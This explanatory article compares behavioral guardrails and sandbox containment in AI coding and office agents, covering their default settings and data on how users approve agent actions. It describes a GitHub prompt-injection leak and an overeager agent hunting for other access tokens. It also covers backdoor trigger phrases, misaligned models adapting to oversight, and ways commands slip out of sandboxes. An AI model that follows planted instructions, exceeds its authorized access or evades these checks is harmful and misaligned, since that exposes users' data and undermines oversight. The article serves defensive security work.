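# Why AI agent builders rely on behavioral guardrails more than on least-privilege containment

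## What guardrails and containment are

An AI agent is a language model that works toward a goal by repeatedly choosing and running tools, such as a command shell, a web browser or an API (an interface that lets one program call another). For example, a coding agent reads a project's files, edits them, runs the tests and tries again if they fail. Because these tools act on real files and accounts, a bad choice can delete someone's work, publish a password or move money.

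Builders can guard against this in two ways. Behavioral guardrails, such as training, written rules, classifiers and reviewing models, change or judge what the agent chooses to do. Containment uses software outside the model to limit what the agent can reach or change, whatever it chooses. *How we contain Claude across products*, by engineers at the AI company Anthropic, advises builders to design containment first and steer the model's behavior second. Anthropic's own coding agent, Claude Code, leaves its sandbox off by default, while OpenAI's Codex starts with one on. Willison (2026), in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, reported that approval by a classifier would become the default on most Claude Code plans that August. Whether builders rely more on guardrails than on containment, and why, depends partly on which measures count as guardrails and which as containment.

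### From request to effect

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a case adapted from the company's internal incident log. A user asked the agent to "clean up old branches" (separate lines of work in a code repository). The agent listed the remote branches, which are on a server shared with colleagues, and issued a command to delete those matching a pattern it had built. The user may have meant only the branches on their own machine.

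The developer builds in the first safeguard when training the model, long before the request. When the user types the request, the harness (the ordinary software around the model, which passes it inputs and runs its tool calls) combines it with descriptions of the tools and the developer's standing instructions to form the model's input. A written rule such as "ask before deleting anything shared" is part of this input. The model then produces text that names a tool and its arguments, in this case a shell command that lists branches, but the command has not yet run. The harness can run it, refuse it, ask the user, or pass it to a classifier, a model that sorts proposed actions into those to allow and those to block.

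Listing branches is harmless, so the command runs and its output returns to the model. At this point an input probe can scan the output for text that looks like an attempt to take over the agent. In Claude Code's auto mode, the probe leaves such text in place and adds a warning. Next the model proposes the deletion, and the harness has the same choices as before. If it lets the command through, the operating system starts it, but a sandbox without network access would keep it from reaching the server. Without such a sandbox, the command reaches the server with a credential, and the server checks whether that credential permits deleting branches. If it does, the server deletes the branch, and the only remaining option is to recover it. Anthropic classes this deletion as irreversible, though a colleague whose copy still had the work could upload the branch again.

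### Behavioral guardrails

Training, written rules, input probes and action classifiers work at different moments, but they all depend on how a model responds to its input. Anthropic describes them as shaping what an agent tends to do without changing what it is capable of doing.

*Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues, 2025) explains the difference through the trusted computing base, the part of a system on which all its security depends. In older systems, that part behaves predictably. For example, a processor with a no-execute bit never runs code from memory marked as data. Training a model never to do X gives a weaker assurance, because the model complies with some probability that varies with the input and context. The paper gives the example of a monitor that correctly denies unauthorized access 99% of the time. If each attempt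 had an independent 1% chance of getting through, an attacker who made 100 attempts would have about a 63% chance (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰) of succeeding at least once. Real attempts are not independent, and attackers can search for inputs that the monitor fails to block.

Any such monitor has two error rates. The false-negative rate is the share of dangerous actions it lets through, and the false-positive rate is the share of harmless actions it blocks. Tuning a classifier to lower one usually raises the other.

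### Three forms of containment

A sandbox is an isolated environment in which the operating system or a virtual machine limits access to files, processes and the network. Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* points out that a sandbox needs both file and network limits. An agent with unrestricted network access could send out keys it finds on disk, and an agent with unrestricted file access could alter the system to escape the sandbox and reach the network.

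The network half of a sandbox is egress control, which limits where the agent's environment can send data. OpenAI's *Running Codex safely* describes the company's own policy, which allows expected destinations, blocks unwanted ones and requires approval for unfamiliar domains. Anthropic's engineers now regard each entry on a list of allowed domains as a grant of every function reachable through that domain. For example, if a permitted site accepts file uploads to any account, the agent can send files to a stranger's account there.

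Scoped credentials are keys or tokens that permit only named operations on named resources, usually for a limited time. The strictest approach is to give the agent no credentials. According to OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*, when Codex runs in OpenAI's cloud, secrets are available while the environment installs its software, and the system removes them before the agent starts. Earlier systems trusted a program to hold its own credentials and to narrow their permissions when it passed them on. *Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents* (2026) argues that a language-model agent does not merit that trust, so a service outside the agent should choose the scope.

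Finally, reversible actions are those whose effects someone can fully undo afterwards with acceptable effort or expense. Version control stores successive states of a project, which makes most code edits reversible. OpenAI advises Codex users to save their work there often so that they can roll back in small steps. Sending an email or leaking a password can't be undone this way.

### Approval prompts

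An approval prompt asks a person to allow or refuse one proposed action. It doesn't fit well under either guardrails or containment. It resembles containment because software stops the agent from proceeding until the person answers, but the quality of the answer depends on the person's knowledge and attention. Anthropic's engineers doubt, for example, that an office worker can judge a shell command that finds and deletes every temporary file in a folder. People also pay less attention as they answer more prompts, an effect known as approval fatigue.

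Saltzer and Schroeder's *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975) already used the word "prescript" for a rule that a program or user must follow before gaining access, so that there is an opportunity for human judgment. Some agents offer a bypass mode, in which they act without approval prompts and, in some products, without a sandbox.

### Least privilege and the confused deputy

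The same 1975 paper gave containment its central rule. Under the principle of least privilege, every program and every user should operate with "the least set of privileges necessary to complete the job". In one of its examples, an airline reservations clerk can make and cancel bookings but cannot print the passenger list for a flight. Saltzer and Schroeder argued that the principle limits the damage from an accident or error and leaves fewer privileged programs to interact in unintended ways or to audit when something goes wrong.

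They also gave two other principles that matter for agents. Complete mediation requires checking every access to every object. Fail-safe defaults start from no access and add permissions, because a mistake in a rule that grants access usually causes a refusal, which someone soon notices, while a mistake in a rule that forbids access can go unnoticed for years. They offered all of these principles as warnings, not as absolute rules.

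For an agent, the "job" is the current task. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* accordingly calls for limiting an agent's permissions to the minimum that task requires and changing them as the task changes. Christodorescu and colleagues give the example of an agent told to comment on one numbered issue on GitLab, a code-sharing site. The agent needs to open that issue and write in its comment box, but needs nothing else in the user's account.

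Most software grants far more, because programs commonly run with ambient authority, meaning permissions that come with the account they run under and apply to every request. The program doesn't have to say which permission it is using or on whose behalf. *The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) describes a case at Tymshare, a company that rented out computer time. The operators had let a compiler write to a system directory, where it kept usage statistics. Users could also name a file to receive the compiler's debugging output. One user named the company's billing file, which was in the same directory. The user wasn't allowed to overwrite it, but the compiler was, and the billing data was lost.

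Hardy traced the problem to the compiler having authority from both the operators and the user, with no way to specify which it was using when it opened a file. Checking for forbidden file names would not have helped for long, because the directory held other sensitive files and some people had legitimate reasons to write there. Hardy favored using capabilities, unforgeable tokens that each identify a resource and authorize its use. A user without a capability for the billing file cannot even point the compiler at it. *Capability Myths Demolished* (Miller, Yee and Shapiro, 2003) makes the more general argument that systems leave room for this confusion when they name resources in one place and record permissions in another.

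The same pattern occurs with agents. In May 2025, Invariant Labs' *GitHub MCP Exploited* showed that a stranger could get someone's agent to leak material from private GitHub repositories by filing an issue in that person's public repository. The issue contained instructions, which the agent followed when its owner asked it to handle new issues. The stranger had no access to the private repositories, but the agent did because, as heise online's *Attack via GitHub MCP server* explains, the connecting software worked on the user's account. Willison, in *GitHub MCP Exploited*, traces the danger to a combination of private data, malicious instructions and a way to send information out. A credential limited to the public repository would have broken that combination by keeping the agent from reaching the private data.

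The term "confused deputy" also has a narrower use. *A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security* (2026) defines it as a case in which (user, target) ∉ **R** but (agent, target) ∈ **R**, where **R** is the set of permitted pairs of party and resource. The definition covers an employee who is not allowed to see all salaries but gets them by asking an agent that may read the personnel database. Strictly, it excludes the GitHub case, because the agent's owner was entitled to the private files.

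In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, written in December 2025, David C, a technical director at Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, called language models "inherently confusable". A database can keep commands apart from data, but a model only predicts the next piece of text from everything before it, including both instructions and documents. Hardy's compiler could be fixed, but by this argument a model can't be, so the sensible course is to use rules that don't themselves rely on a model to limit what it can do.

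### Likelihood and damage

Anthropic's engineers divide an agent's risk into how likely a failure is and how much damage it could do. They use "blast radius" to mean the most damage an agent could do with the access it holds. If *p* is the chance of a failure during a task and *B* is the blast radius, the expected harm is at most *p* × *B*. Guardrails mainly lower *p*, and containment mainly lowers *B*.

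| Safeguard | Where it acts | What its quality depends on | What it mainly lowers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training, written rules | Before the model chooses | The model's dispositions | Likelihood |
| Input probe | When tool results return | The probe's accuracy | Likelihood |
| Action classifier | Between choice and execution | The classifier's accuracy | Likelihood |
| Approval prompt | Between choice and execution | A person's attention and knowledge | Likelihood |
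| Sandbox with egress control | While a command runs | Where the boundary lies | Damage |
| Scoped credential | At the service | Which operations the token permits | Damage |
| Reversible action | After the effect | Whether a usable earlier state exists | Lasting damage |

Estimates of *p* come from tests, and a new model or a new attack can make them wrong, but a builder can in principle work out *B* beforehand from the agent's permissions. Anthropic reports that better training and safeguards have steadily reduced *p*, the chance of failure, while *B*, the potential damage, keeps growing as agents become more capable and get more access.

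Containment can also lower the likelihood of failure. A closed network, for example, makes leaks impossible.

### Two hard cases

An action classifier inside the harness is a behavioral guardrail because it relies on a model's judgment about danger and consent. Its enforcement resembles containment, since ordinary software stops the command when the classifier returns "block", whatever the agent outputs. Anthropic also withholds the agent's explanations and the tool results from its classifier so that neither can influence its decision. But if the classifier wrongly allows an action, that action runs with all the access the agent has.

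A fixed rule at the same point in the harness is containment, though it checks only one call at a time. *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization* (Mellafe Zuvic, 2026) describes an agent that is allowed to change the account that receives a merchant's payouts. Giving the agent this tool determines only which operations are available, and a format check would accept any well-formed account number, including an attacker's. Mellafe Zuvic's program, ScopeGate, compares the number with a list of verified accounts that the operator wrote, and blocks any number not on it. No model takes part in the decision. The list must also come from a source the model cannot influence, because planted text that corrupts the call could otherwise corrupt the list.

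The other difficult case is a sandbox that the agent may ask to leave. When a command fails inside Claude Code's sandbox, the model can propose running it again outside. According to Anthropic's documentation, a person decides, a classifier decides, or the command runs without review, depending on the mode. A standing rule that allows the command also approves the retry. The sandbox no longer contains the retried command, so the user relies on an approval prompt or a guardrail, or has neither. A strict setting makes the harness ignore the request, so that only shell commands the user has exempted can run outside the sandbox. Even then, the sandbox covers only shell commands, and Claude Code's own file tools run outside it.

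Codex has a similar exit from its sandbox. OpenAI's *Auto-review* describes a second agent that can replace the person in judging requests to cross the sandbox boundary. OpenAI calls this "a reviewer swap, not a permission grant", which is accurate in that the sandbox's settings stay the same and actions inside it need no review. But an approved action does cross the boundary, and OpenAI acknowledges that the reviewer is not a deterministic guarantee.

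### Four sources of harm

Safeguards also differ in which causes of harm they can address. One cause is user misuse, which can be malicious or careless, as when a user tells the agent to run a destructive command without understanding it. Classifiers that compare an action with the user's wishes have little basis for flagging misuse, because the user asked for the action. The same problem arises when an outsider tricks an employee into pasting a harmful prompt. Containment still works if the user cannot disable it, but on a personal laptop the user usually can.

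Agents can also do harm that nobody intends, through honest mistakes and overeager actions. An agent that deletes a shared resource because it took it for a test copy has made an honest mistake. An overeager action is meant to serve the user's goal but goes beyond what the user authorized. In one of Anthropic's examples, an agent hit a login error and began searching configuration files for other access tokens. Auto mode's classifier is tuned mainly to detect these two kinds of failure.

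In a prompt injection, an outsider tries to redirect the agent by planting text in material it reads, as in the GitHub issue. If this works, the outsider can use the agent's access for their own purposes.

The remaining source is a model with aims of its own. Anthropic's engineers wrote in the auto mode post that they did not currently see this in practice, though they evaluate every model they release for it. Such a model is particularly hard for guardrails to stop because it could reason about the oversight and adapt to it. Mellafe Zuvic describes a related case, in which an attacker tampers with a model so that a trigger phrase sets off an action the attacker chose, and notes that detecting such tampering remains an open research problem. ScopeGate would refuse the payout to an unlisted account regardless of what prompted the call, but it does not limit what the model writes to its user.

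## What agent products do by default

In late 2026, agent products differ widely in the safeguards they provide by default. OpenAI's Codex and the code editor Zed run an agent's commands in a sandbox. Anthropic runs claude.ai's code on its own servers and Claude Cowork's code in a virtual machine, so users of both get containment without configuring it. Claude Code and the GitHub Copilot app leave their local sandboxes off, and Claude Code now uses a classifier to review what the agent does. OpenClaw and similar programs run with the user's full privileges.

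By default, Claude Code relies more on behavioral guardrails than on containment, but Codex does not, even though both serve programmers and run on the same laptops. When a sandbox is on, it usually restricts file changes and network use much more tightly than it restricts access to credentials.

### Coding agents on the user's machine

Like other programs, an agent running on a laptop has its user's access to files, the network and stored keys unless its developer restricts that access.

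Codex restricts its agent considerably by default. OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*, as of June 2026, describes a sandbox that the operating system enforces and a policy on when the agent must ask for approval. Commands can write only to the workspace (the folder where the user started Codex) and to temporary directories, and they have no network access. Inside the workspace, the `.git` directory, which holds the project's version history and settings, stays read-only. Codex answers web searches from an index that OpenAI maintains instead of fetching live pages, which reduces its exposure to planted instructions.

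Reading is much less restricted. According to OpenAI, Codex can read files almost anywhere on the machine in its default mode. OpenAI's *Sandbox* explains how to make particular files unreadable, but the user has to set this up.

Codex asks the user before writing elsewhere or reaching the network. OpenAI recommends write access for folders tracked by version control and read-only access for others, so the agent can edit freely mainly where the user can undo its edits. If the user turns on network access, commands can connect to any destination unless the user also enables a separate proxy that checks destinations.

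These defaults still held in the autumn. In September 2026, OpenAI listed asking for approval as the mode that is always available. Desktop app users had to enable Auto-review or full access in the settings before they could select either. In November, *Inside the Codex sandbox* (Bolin, 2026) described Codex as enforcing file and network limits on macOS, Linux and Windows.

Most of the agent's actions run inside the sandbox without review. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) gives an illustrative snapshot of use inside OpenAI, in which 9,280 of 10,000 actions stayed within the sandbox and the other 720 went to the reviewing agent. The ratio depends on the task and the settings, and OpenAI's own settings differ from the product's. OpenAI explained in May 2026 that its administrators require employees to keep Codex in a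 sandbox, whereas customers can choose full access. The administrators also let employees' agents view pull requests (proposed code changes) and read server logs outside the sandbox without approval.

At launch, Claude Code could read files freely but needed permission to write, run a shell command or use the network. Anthropic's engineers call this the simplest possible defense. They thought it would work because the typical user was a developer who could read a shell command and already installed software from untrusted sources several times a week. Users developed approval fatigue within weeks, and the engineers added an optional operating-system sandbox. In March 2026, Claude Code still asked by default before running commands or changing files.

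That changed on August 14, when Anthropic made auto mode the default for new sessions on its Pro, Max and Team plans. Enterprise and API customers at first had to opt in, which gave their administrators time to review the change. As of December 2026, according to Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode*, interactive sessions in the terminal and the VS Code editor start in auto mode on any plan in version 2.1.283 and later. In October, Anthropic also announced that auto mode would become the default for new sessions in most Claude apps on the Pro, Max and Team plans.

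The sandbox is off by default. According to Anthropic's *Configure the sandboxed Bash tool*, as of December 2026, a user must turn it on with a command or in a settings file, and on Windows it works only inside the Linux subsystem. So in a default session, any command the classifier allows runs with the user's own access to files, the network and stored keys.

Claude Code still has some fixed rules. It asks before certain deletions of critical directories, and this prompt stays on in bypass mode unless the user turns it off. A user's rule forbidding a tool applies in every mode. But these rules cover particular actions, and the classifier has to judge most of the rest.

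In the spring, Anthropic's engineers had called auto mode "one layer of defense-in-depth inside a sandbox, not a substitute for one", but the default provides the classifier without the sandbox. They also wrote that the model layer has to compensate when containment isn't available, and that they designed auto mode for this purpose. On macOS and Linux, though, containment is available and the user hasn't turned it on.

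Codex and Claude Code have different defaults on macOS and Linux even though they use the same sandboxing tools, Apple's built-in Seatbelt on macOS and bubblewrap on Linux. Anthropic gave a practical reason in March 2026, saying that its sandbox was safe but "high-maintenance" because users had to configure each new capability. OpenAI faced a similar problem but kept its sandbox on, and Codex prompts the user when an action falls outside it.

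### Sandboxes in code editors

Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent, also moved toward containment. Its *Agent Sandboxing* describes the version 2.0 sandbox for macOS, which applies when the "Run in Sandbox" setting is on. Sandboxed commands can read the filesystem, except for files the user has told Cursor to ignore, and can write to the open workspace and the `/tmp` directory. They have no network access. The agent can ask the user for permission to run a command outside the sandbox.

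Cursor previously relied on lists of commands that could run without approval, but found that people made these lists too broad. For instance, allowing a shell such as `zsh` allows nearly any command typed into it. The company chose a sandbox over more detailed lists. At first, it offered the sandbox only on the Pro, Pro Plus and Ultra plans, and the editor used the old lists for models that didn't support sandboxing.

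In version 2.5, Cursor added three levels of network access for sandboxed commands: domains that the project names, those domains plus Cursor's built-in list, or the whole internet. One user of version 2.5.20 complained that sandbox features had "drifted" into their workspace and were blocking a remote database. This suggests that the sandbox was active for at least one person who hadn't knowingly chosen it, but one complaint can't establish the default for everyone. *Agenten-Sandbox* (Cornelißen, 2026) lists Cursor, Codex, Claude Code and Copilot as having built-in sandboxes as of October 2026. However, Claude Code and the Copilot app show that a product can have a sandbox without running inside it.

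Zed turned on its sandbox for all users in release 1.14. By default, the agent's terminal commands and its tool for fetching web pages can't write outside the project, write to `.git` or make network requests. The agent can request more access, and the user sees which privilege it is requesting and its stated reason. It can't request write access to `.git`, because `.git` can contain hooks, scripts that would later run outside the sandbox.

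Zed's developers also explain why a rule against a command is a poor replacement for a sandbox. An agent can easily evade a rule that blocks anything beginning with `git` by putting the command in a script, starting it through another shell or making the same change with Python. An operating-system sandbox checks the write itself, whichever command attempts it.

However, Zed's sandbox covers only the agent's terminal and fetch tools. It doesn't cover the file-editing tool, other companies' agents running in the editor, or MCP servers, which are programs that connect an agent to other tools and data. A malicious agent could also use an ordinary edit to leave code in the project that runs with the user's privileges when the user next builds the software from a normal terminal, even if the agent's own commands all stayed in the sandbox. On Windows, Zed has no sandbox for shells outside the Linux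 subsystem.

GitHub (2026) announced local sandboxing for the Copilot desktop app on September 23, 2026, as a public preview that is off by default. Users turn it on for each project and can then set limits on folders, the network and credentials. If the operating system can't enforce the chosen limits, the shell fails with an error instead of running without a sandbox. These settings apply only to sessions on the user's own machine, not to Copilot's separate cloud sandbox sessions.

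### Containers and virtual machines

Agents that run away from the user's files start from the opposite position, because the developer must add whatever access they are to have.

Claude.ai can write and run code as well as chat. According to Anthropic, the code runs on isolated servers in a container built with gVisor, which sits between a program and the host's operating system. The container's files last only for the session, and the code can't reach the user's computer. Before launch, the engineers therefore did mostly conventional security work, protecting Anthropic's servers from the code and keeping customers separate from one another. The lack of a lasting workspace also limits what the agent can do. Claude.ai can still use connectors to reach outside services, and what it can do there depends on those connections as well as on the container.

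The cloud version of Codex runs in containers that OpenAI manages. It can use the network while it installs the project's software, but the agent then starts offline unless the user has enabled internet access. The container prevents the agent from accessing the user's machine and unrelated data.

Claude Cowork does office work on a person's own desktop, so it needs access to some of the user's files. Anthropic's engineers first put the whole agent in a virtual machine with its own operating-system kernel, files and processes. The agent could see the folder the user selected and a folder of Claude settings, but nothing else on the computer. The user's credentials stayed in the computer's keychain, outside the virtual machine, and the agent received a session token with reduced permissions. It could connect only to approved domains. The user's folder can be read-only, writable, or writable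 without permission to delete.

The engineers later moved two parts out of the virtual machine. One was the agent loop, the part of the harness that calls the model and passes on its tool calls. While the loop ran inside, Cowork was unusable whenever the virtual machine failed to start. Now Cowork can still answer the user and help with the fault. The code that the agent runs stayed inside, and Anthropic judges the loss of security minimal because the virtual machine still limits that code's access to files and the network.

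But the first version of Cowork had one advantage over Claude Code, which was that no outside process could exempt a command from containment. Claude Code has a privileged process outside its sandbox that decides for each command whether to enforce the sandbox, and a planted prompt or a tired user can get that process to make an exception. Now that Cowork's loop has moved out, its security again depends partly on how well software outside the boundary handles the agent's requests.

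The other part was the MCP servers installed on the user's computer. Inside the virtual machine, they were hard to audit and broke when the virtual machine updated, and some needed to reach local programs such as databases. They now run on the host, where Anthropic treats them like any other user-installed software and administrators decide which to allow. A local server can therefore do things for the agent that the virtual machine would prevent the agent's own code from doing.

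Anthropic's engineers say these designs differ because Cowork's office workers need a fixed boundary, while developers can supervise more of what Claude Code does. That explanation fits Anthropic's own products but not the wider market, because Codex and Zed also serve developers and turn on a sandbox by default.

### Agents with the user's full privileges

OpenClaw, Nanobot and PicoClaw are general-purpose agents that people install on their own machines. *Local LLM Agents as Vulnerable Runtimes* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes them as complete programs that run with the full privileges of whoever launches them. They can have access to the shell, files, the browser, messaging applications, and stored passwords and API keys.

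Every internal component has those same privileges, from the part that assembles the prompt to the part that loads add-ons. Zhang and colleagues conclude that no internal boundary would contain a fault in any of them. For example, if an add-on loader runs a malicious file, the file can reach whatever the agent can reach, even if every other component works correctly. They contrast this with agent software libraries, where the developer of the surrounding application decides its privileges.

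The premise holds most strongly for the program's default installation, where only the model's behavior and the program's own checks protect the user's account from a bad choice. It doesn't hold for every deployment. "Full privileges" give the agent much less access when it runs under a separate account on an otherwise empty virtual machine. OpenAI runs persistent agents like OpenClaw with Codex's sandbox, Auto-review and a separate identity for the agent, but a home user may be unable to do the engineering this requires.

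The table sets out what the agent's commands can reach if the user changes nothing. Cursor's row applies when its sandbox setting is active.

| Product | Date or version | Sandbox | Files and network | Credentials |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Codex, local | June to November 2026 | On | Reads almost anywhere, writes to workspace, no network | Key files readable unless the user denies access |
| Claude Code | December 2026 | Off | The user's own access | The user's own access |
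| Cursor on macOS | 2.0 | On in "Run in Sandbox" | Reads most files, writes to workspace and `/tmp`, no network | Key files readable unless ignored |
| Zed | 1.14 | On | Writes to project but not `.git`, no network | No reading limit among the default rules |
| GitHub Copilot app, local | September 2026 | Off | The user's own access | Separate settings once the sandbox is on |
| claude.ai | May 2026 | Server container | Temporary files only | Connectors hold access to outside services |
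| Claude Cowork | May 2026 | Virtual machine | Selected folder, approved domains | User's keychain stays outside |
| OpenClaw | June 2026 | No internal boundary | The user's own access | Stored keys and passwords within reach |

### Credentials inside a sandbox

A product can have a filesystem sandbox and still hold broad credentials. Claude Code is an example, and Anthropic lists what its sandbox leaves open. Even after a user turns the sandbox on, commands can read most of the machine, including `~/.ssh`, where people keep keys for logging in to other computers, and `~/.aws/credentials`, which holds keys to Amazon's cloud. Commands also inherit any secrets in Claude Code's environment variables, the named values a program receives when it starts. Users can close these gaps with further settings.

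The network limit makes such keys less useful to an attacker, in Codex and Cursor as well, but only while the network stays closed. In Claude Code, the list of allowed domains starts empty, and the permission mode determines what happens when a command tries to reach a host not on the list. A user who approves a connection to install a package may also give the command a way to send out a key it has already read.

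Tools that run outside the sandbox are another way around it. In Claude Code, blocking sandboxed commands from reading a file doesn't block the built-in file-reading tool, and the domain list doesn't restrict the built-in tool for fetching web pages. Separate permission rules govern both tools. Local MCP servers run with the user's full access. A perfect limit on local files would not have prevented the GitHub leak described earlier, because the agent took the private material through an account connection its owner had authorized.

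For such connections, Codex asks for approval when a tool is labeled as having side effects, and always when it is labeled as destructive. This check depends on the tool's developer labeling it accurately. It applies to individual calls and doesn't change the connected account's permissions.

By default, none of the local coding agents limits credentials to the task, so even the best-contained of them falls short of least privilege. Credentials can be handled separately, however. Cowork gives its virtual machine a token that Anthropic can revoke without affecting the user's own login, and Codex's cloud version removes secrets before the agent starts. Once a user turns on its sandbox, the Copilot app has one setting for the credentials that Git uses to reach a server and another for GitHub's command-line tool.

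### What developers disclose

These products are a small and well-documented part of the market. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) covers more of it, with 30 prominent agents available by the end of 2025. Of these, 12 are chat products, 5 are browser agents and 13 are enterprise platforms, on which businesses build agents to automate their work. The Index includes Claude Code and Codex because they can do general tasks through code, but it leaves out coding-only products such as GitHub Copilot.

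Seven annotators filled in 45 fields for each agent, 1,350 in all. Each annotator covered particular kinds of field, so the same person judged sandboxing, for example, across products. At least one other annotator reviewed every entry, and the team settled 37 discrepancies by discussion. They used public documents, websites and demonstrations, and didn't test how the agents behaved. They wrote "None" when they had confirmed that something was absent and "None found" when they had found no public information. Developers had four weeks to correct the entries, but only four of the 30 made substantive comments.

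Staufer and colleagues found documentation of a sandbox or virtual machine for 9 of the 30 agents, mainly developer tools and browser agents. Nine agents had no documented guardrails. Seven of the 13 enterprise platforms described options for setting up guardrails but no sandboxing or other containment, which is the Index's best support for the claim that builders rely more on guardrails than on containment.

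The other 21 agents may have had sandboxes that their developers did not disclose. The team found no public information for 135 of the 240 fields on safety, evaluation and social impact. Manus and Moonshot AI each had information in only one of eight safety fields. When a developer discloses so little, the lack of information about sandboxing is weak evidence that its agent has none. An enterprise platform may well isolate customers' agents on its own servers without publishing the details. According to the AI Agent Index site, the missing safety frameworks for Chinese products may likewise reflect documentation habits.

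Documentation can also make a product look better contained than it is in ordinary use. The Index found information in all eight safety fields only for Claude Code, yet Claude Code's sandbox is off by default. The Index's figures predate changes that Anthropic and Zed made to their defaults.

Staufer and colleagues use "guardrail" for technical protections in general, including limits on what an agent's tools may do, which are a form of containment. They found such limits for eight agents. Their figures therefore can't give a simple ratio of guardrails to containment across the market.

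Two of their case studies show differences in containment that don't appear in the count of sandboxes. They found no containment for Comet, a browser agent from the AI company Perplexity, beyond measures against prompt injection, although it acts with very little human involvement once a user gives it a task. For HubSpot's Breeze, which builds agents for business workflows, they found that tool permissions and user roles constrain the agent, which works mainly on internal databases and the organization's own tools. They call this a natural sandbox. Breeze requires approval for actions by default, but businesses can let agents that start automatically run in the background without it. Containing those agents then depends on the roles and permissions that the business assigned.

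## How people use prompts and sandboxes

Users can change most of these defaults, and many do. People approve nearly every prompt Claude Code shows them, and many write rules or choose modes that stop the prompts from appearing. Some Codex users turn its sandbox off or let commands run outside it. Sandboxes greatly reduce the number of prompts, but fewer than 40% of agent users in a small 2026 survey used one. Most of the usage figures come from the companies that sell the agents.

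### Approval rates

In March 2026, Anthropic wrote that Claude Code users accepted 93% of permission prompts, and in August it put the figure at 97%. It didn't explain the difference. People who disliked prompts could have moved to auto mode in between, so the two figures may describe different groups of users. The rise is therefore poor evidence that users became less careful.

A high approval rate doesn't prove that users are careless, because most commands a coding agent proposes are harmless and an attentive reviewer would also approve nearly all of them. OpenAI's reviewing agent, which doesn't get tired, approves around 99% of requests, according to Trębacz and colleagues. If one prompt in 100 is dangerous, a user who approves 97 of the 100 may have refused the dangerous one or let it through.

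Anthropic also compared permission prompts with plans, in which Claude Code describes what it intends to do before it starts. Users reject 39% of plans but only 3% of individual permission requests, so they are willing to push back on the agent. But they may reject a plan just because they prefer another approach, so the 39% doesn't measure how well they notice danger.

Plans are also easier to judge. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) compares what different products show users when they ask for approval. Users get the most information when they approve a whole plan or a file edit with a preview of the changes. Most prompts show a raw command on a single line, which gives users the least information. Some show only a question such as "Allow this action?"

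Users who read a command may still not know what it will do. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) gives the example of `python3 setup.py`, which looks like a routine installation step but runs whatever code the script contains. The paper covers 290 reports of agents damaging files and classifies user review as a contributing factor in 105 of them. In 80, the action was approved automatically, and in 31 the user approved a prompt that didn't make the effect clear (some reports involved both). These counts don't measure how often review fails, because a user who stops a harmful command has no damage to report.

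Developers also approve requests because they have work to finish. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of how software practitioners make permission decisions, argues that repeated approval may reflect habit, fatigue or a need to keep moving rather than growing trust. It warns vendors not to assume that a user who often clicks "allow" wants the same decision made automatically in future. It also suggests that prompts could show whether an action is recoverable, to help users decide which prompts deserve their attention.

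There is still little independent evidence on these habits. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) notes that a developer using an agent has to check both the code it writes and the actions it takes, but researchers have studied the two kinds of checking separately. Most work on permission prompts concerns people outside software development. Little is known about whether developers who review an agent's code closely also read its permission requests closely, so developers were surveyed about both for the study.

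### Rules and modes that remove prompts

Claude Code users can write an allow-rule, which lets any matching command run without a prompt. Anthropic reports that, as of June 2026, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had written at least one such rule for shell commands, and that the share was growing by about 5 percentage points every five weeks.

Many of these rules are broad. Anthropic found that 5% allow any shell command and another 43% allow any command that starts an interpreter such as Python or Node. In practice the second kind permits almost as much as the first, because a Python program can delete files, open network connections or start other programs. Anthropic's wording leaves it unclear whether these are percentages of all active users or of those who had written a rule. In the first case, nearly everyone who wrote a rule wrote a broad one. In the second, about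 half did, or roughly a quarter of all active users.

Anthropic also reported that 62% of users had either used bypass mode or clicked "don't ask again" on a shell command. This figure includes both people who silenced one prompt and people who never see prompts. The share of interactive sessions that started in bypass mode, 25%, is a better measure of routine use.

Some of those sessions may have been well contained. Anthropic publishes a ready-made container for Claude Code so that the agent can run unattended without asking for approval. In bypass mode, the container takes the place of the approval prompts, but an agent running directly on a laptop has neither safeguard. The 25% includes both kinds of session, and Anthropic doesn't say how many there were of each.

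Users also grant more autonomy as they gain experience. Resilient Cyber's *The Human in the Loop Illusion*, a newsletter article on an earlier Anthropic study, reports that people with fewer than 50 sessions approved everything automatically about 20% of the time, rising to over 40% by 750 sessions. Anthropic's engineers add that experienced users interrupt the agent more often, which they interpret as a shift from checking each step to stepping in when something goes wrong. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* describes the increase in interventions as modest. An interruption only helps if the user notices the problem before the damage is done, and Anthropic's engineers acknowledge that this gets harder as agents write more ambitious commands or work in groups.

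OpenAI has seen similar habits among users of Codex, which has a sandbox on by default. Codex often has to stop and ask about ordinary network requests and simple Python scripts. Trębacz and colleagues describe three ways the resulting frustration weakens security. Some users switch to Full Access, where the sandbox no longer blocks anything and only the model's training limits what it does. Others write rules that let whole categories of commands run outside the sandbox. Still others keep the prompts but approve commands they don't fully understand.

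Trębacz and colleagues don't say how many users switch to Full Access, but they found that a "sizable minority" of users in OpenAI's internal traffic allowed every command beginning with `python`. One configuration file always allowed `codex exec --yolo`, which starts a second copy of Codex with no sandbox or prompts. So people at an AI company also make exceptions broad enough to bypass the sandbox.

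A broad allow rule removes more protection in Codex than in a default Claude Code session. Claude Code's commands already run with the user's own access, so a rule allowing Python removes only the prompt. In Codex, the same rule also removes the sandbox. An agent that is sandboxed by default may therefore be less contained after a few weeks of use.

Some users want to keep their approval prompts. In the forum thread *Cursor Settings > Agents > Run Mode*, one person complained that Cursor kept pushing them toward Auto-review, its classifier-based mode, after they had chosen to approve commands themselves. A Cursor employee replied that Auto-review was safer for people who "simply click Run on every command", but accepted that this user wasn't one of them. Cursor gave no figures on how many users fall into each group.

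### The experiment with 1,053 testers

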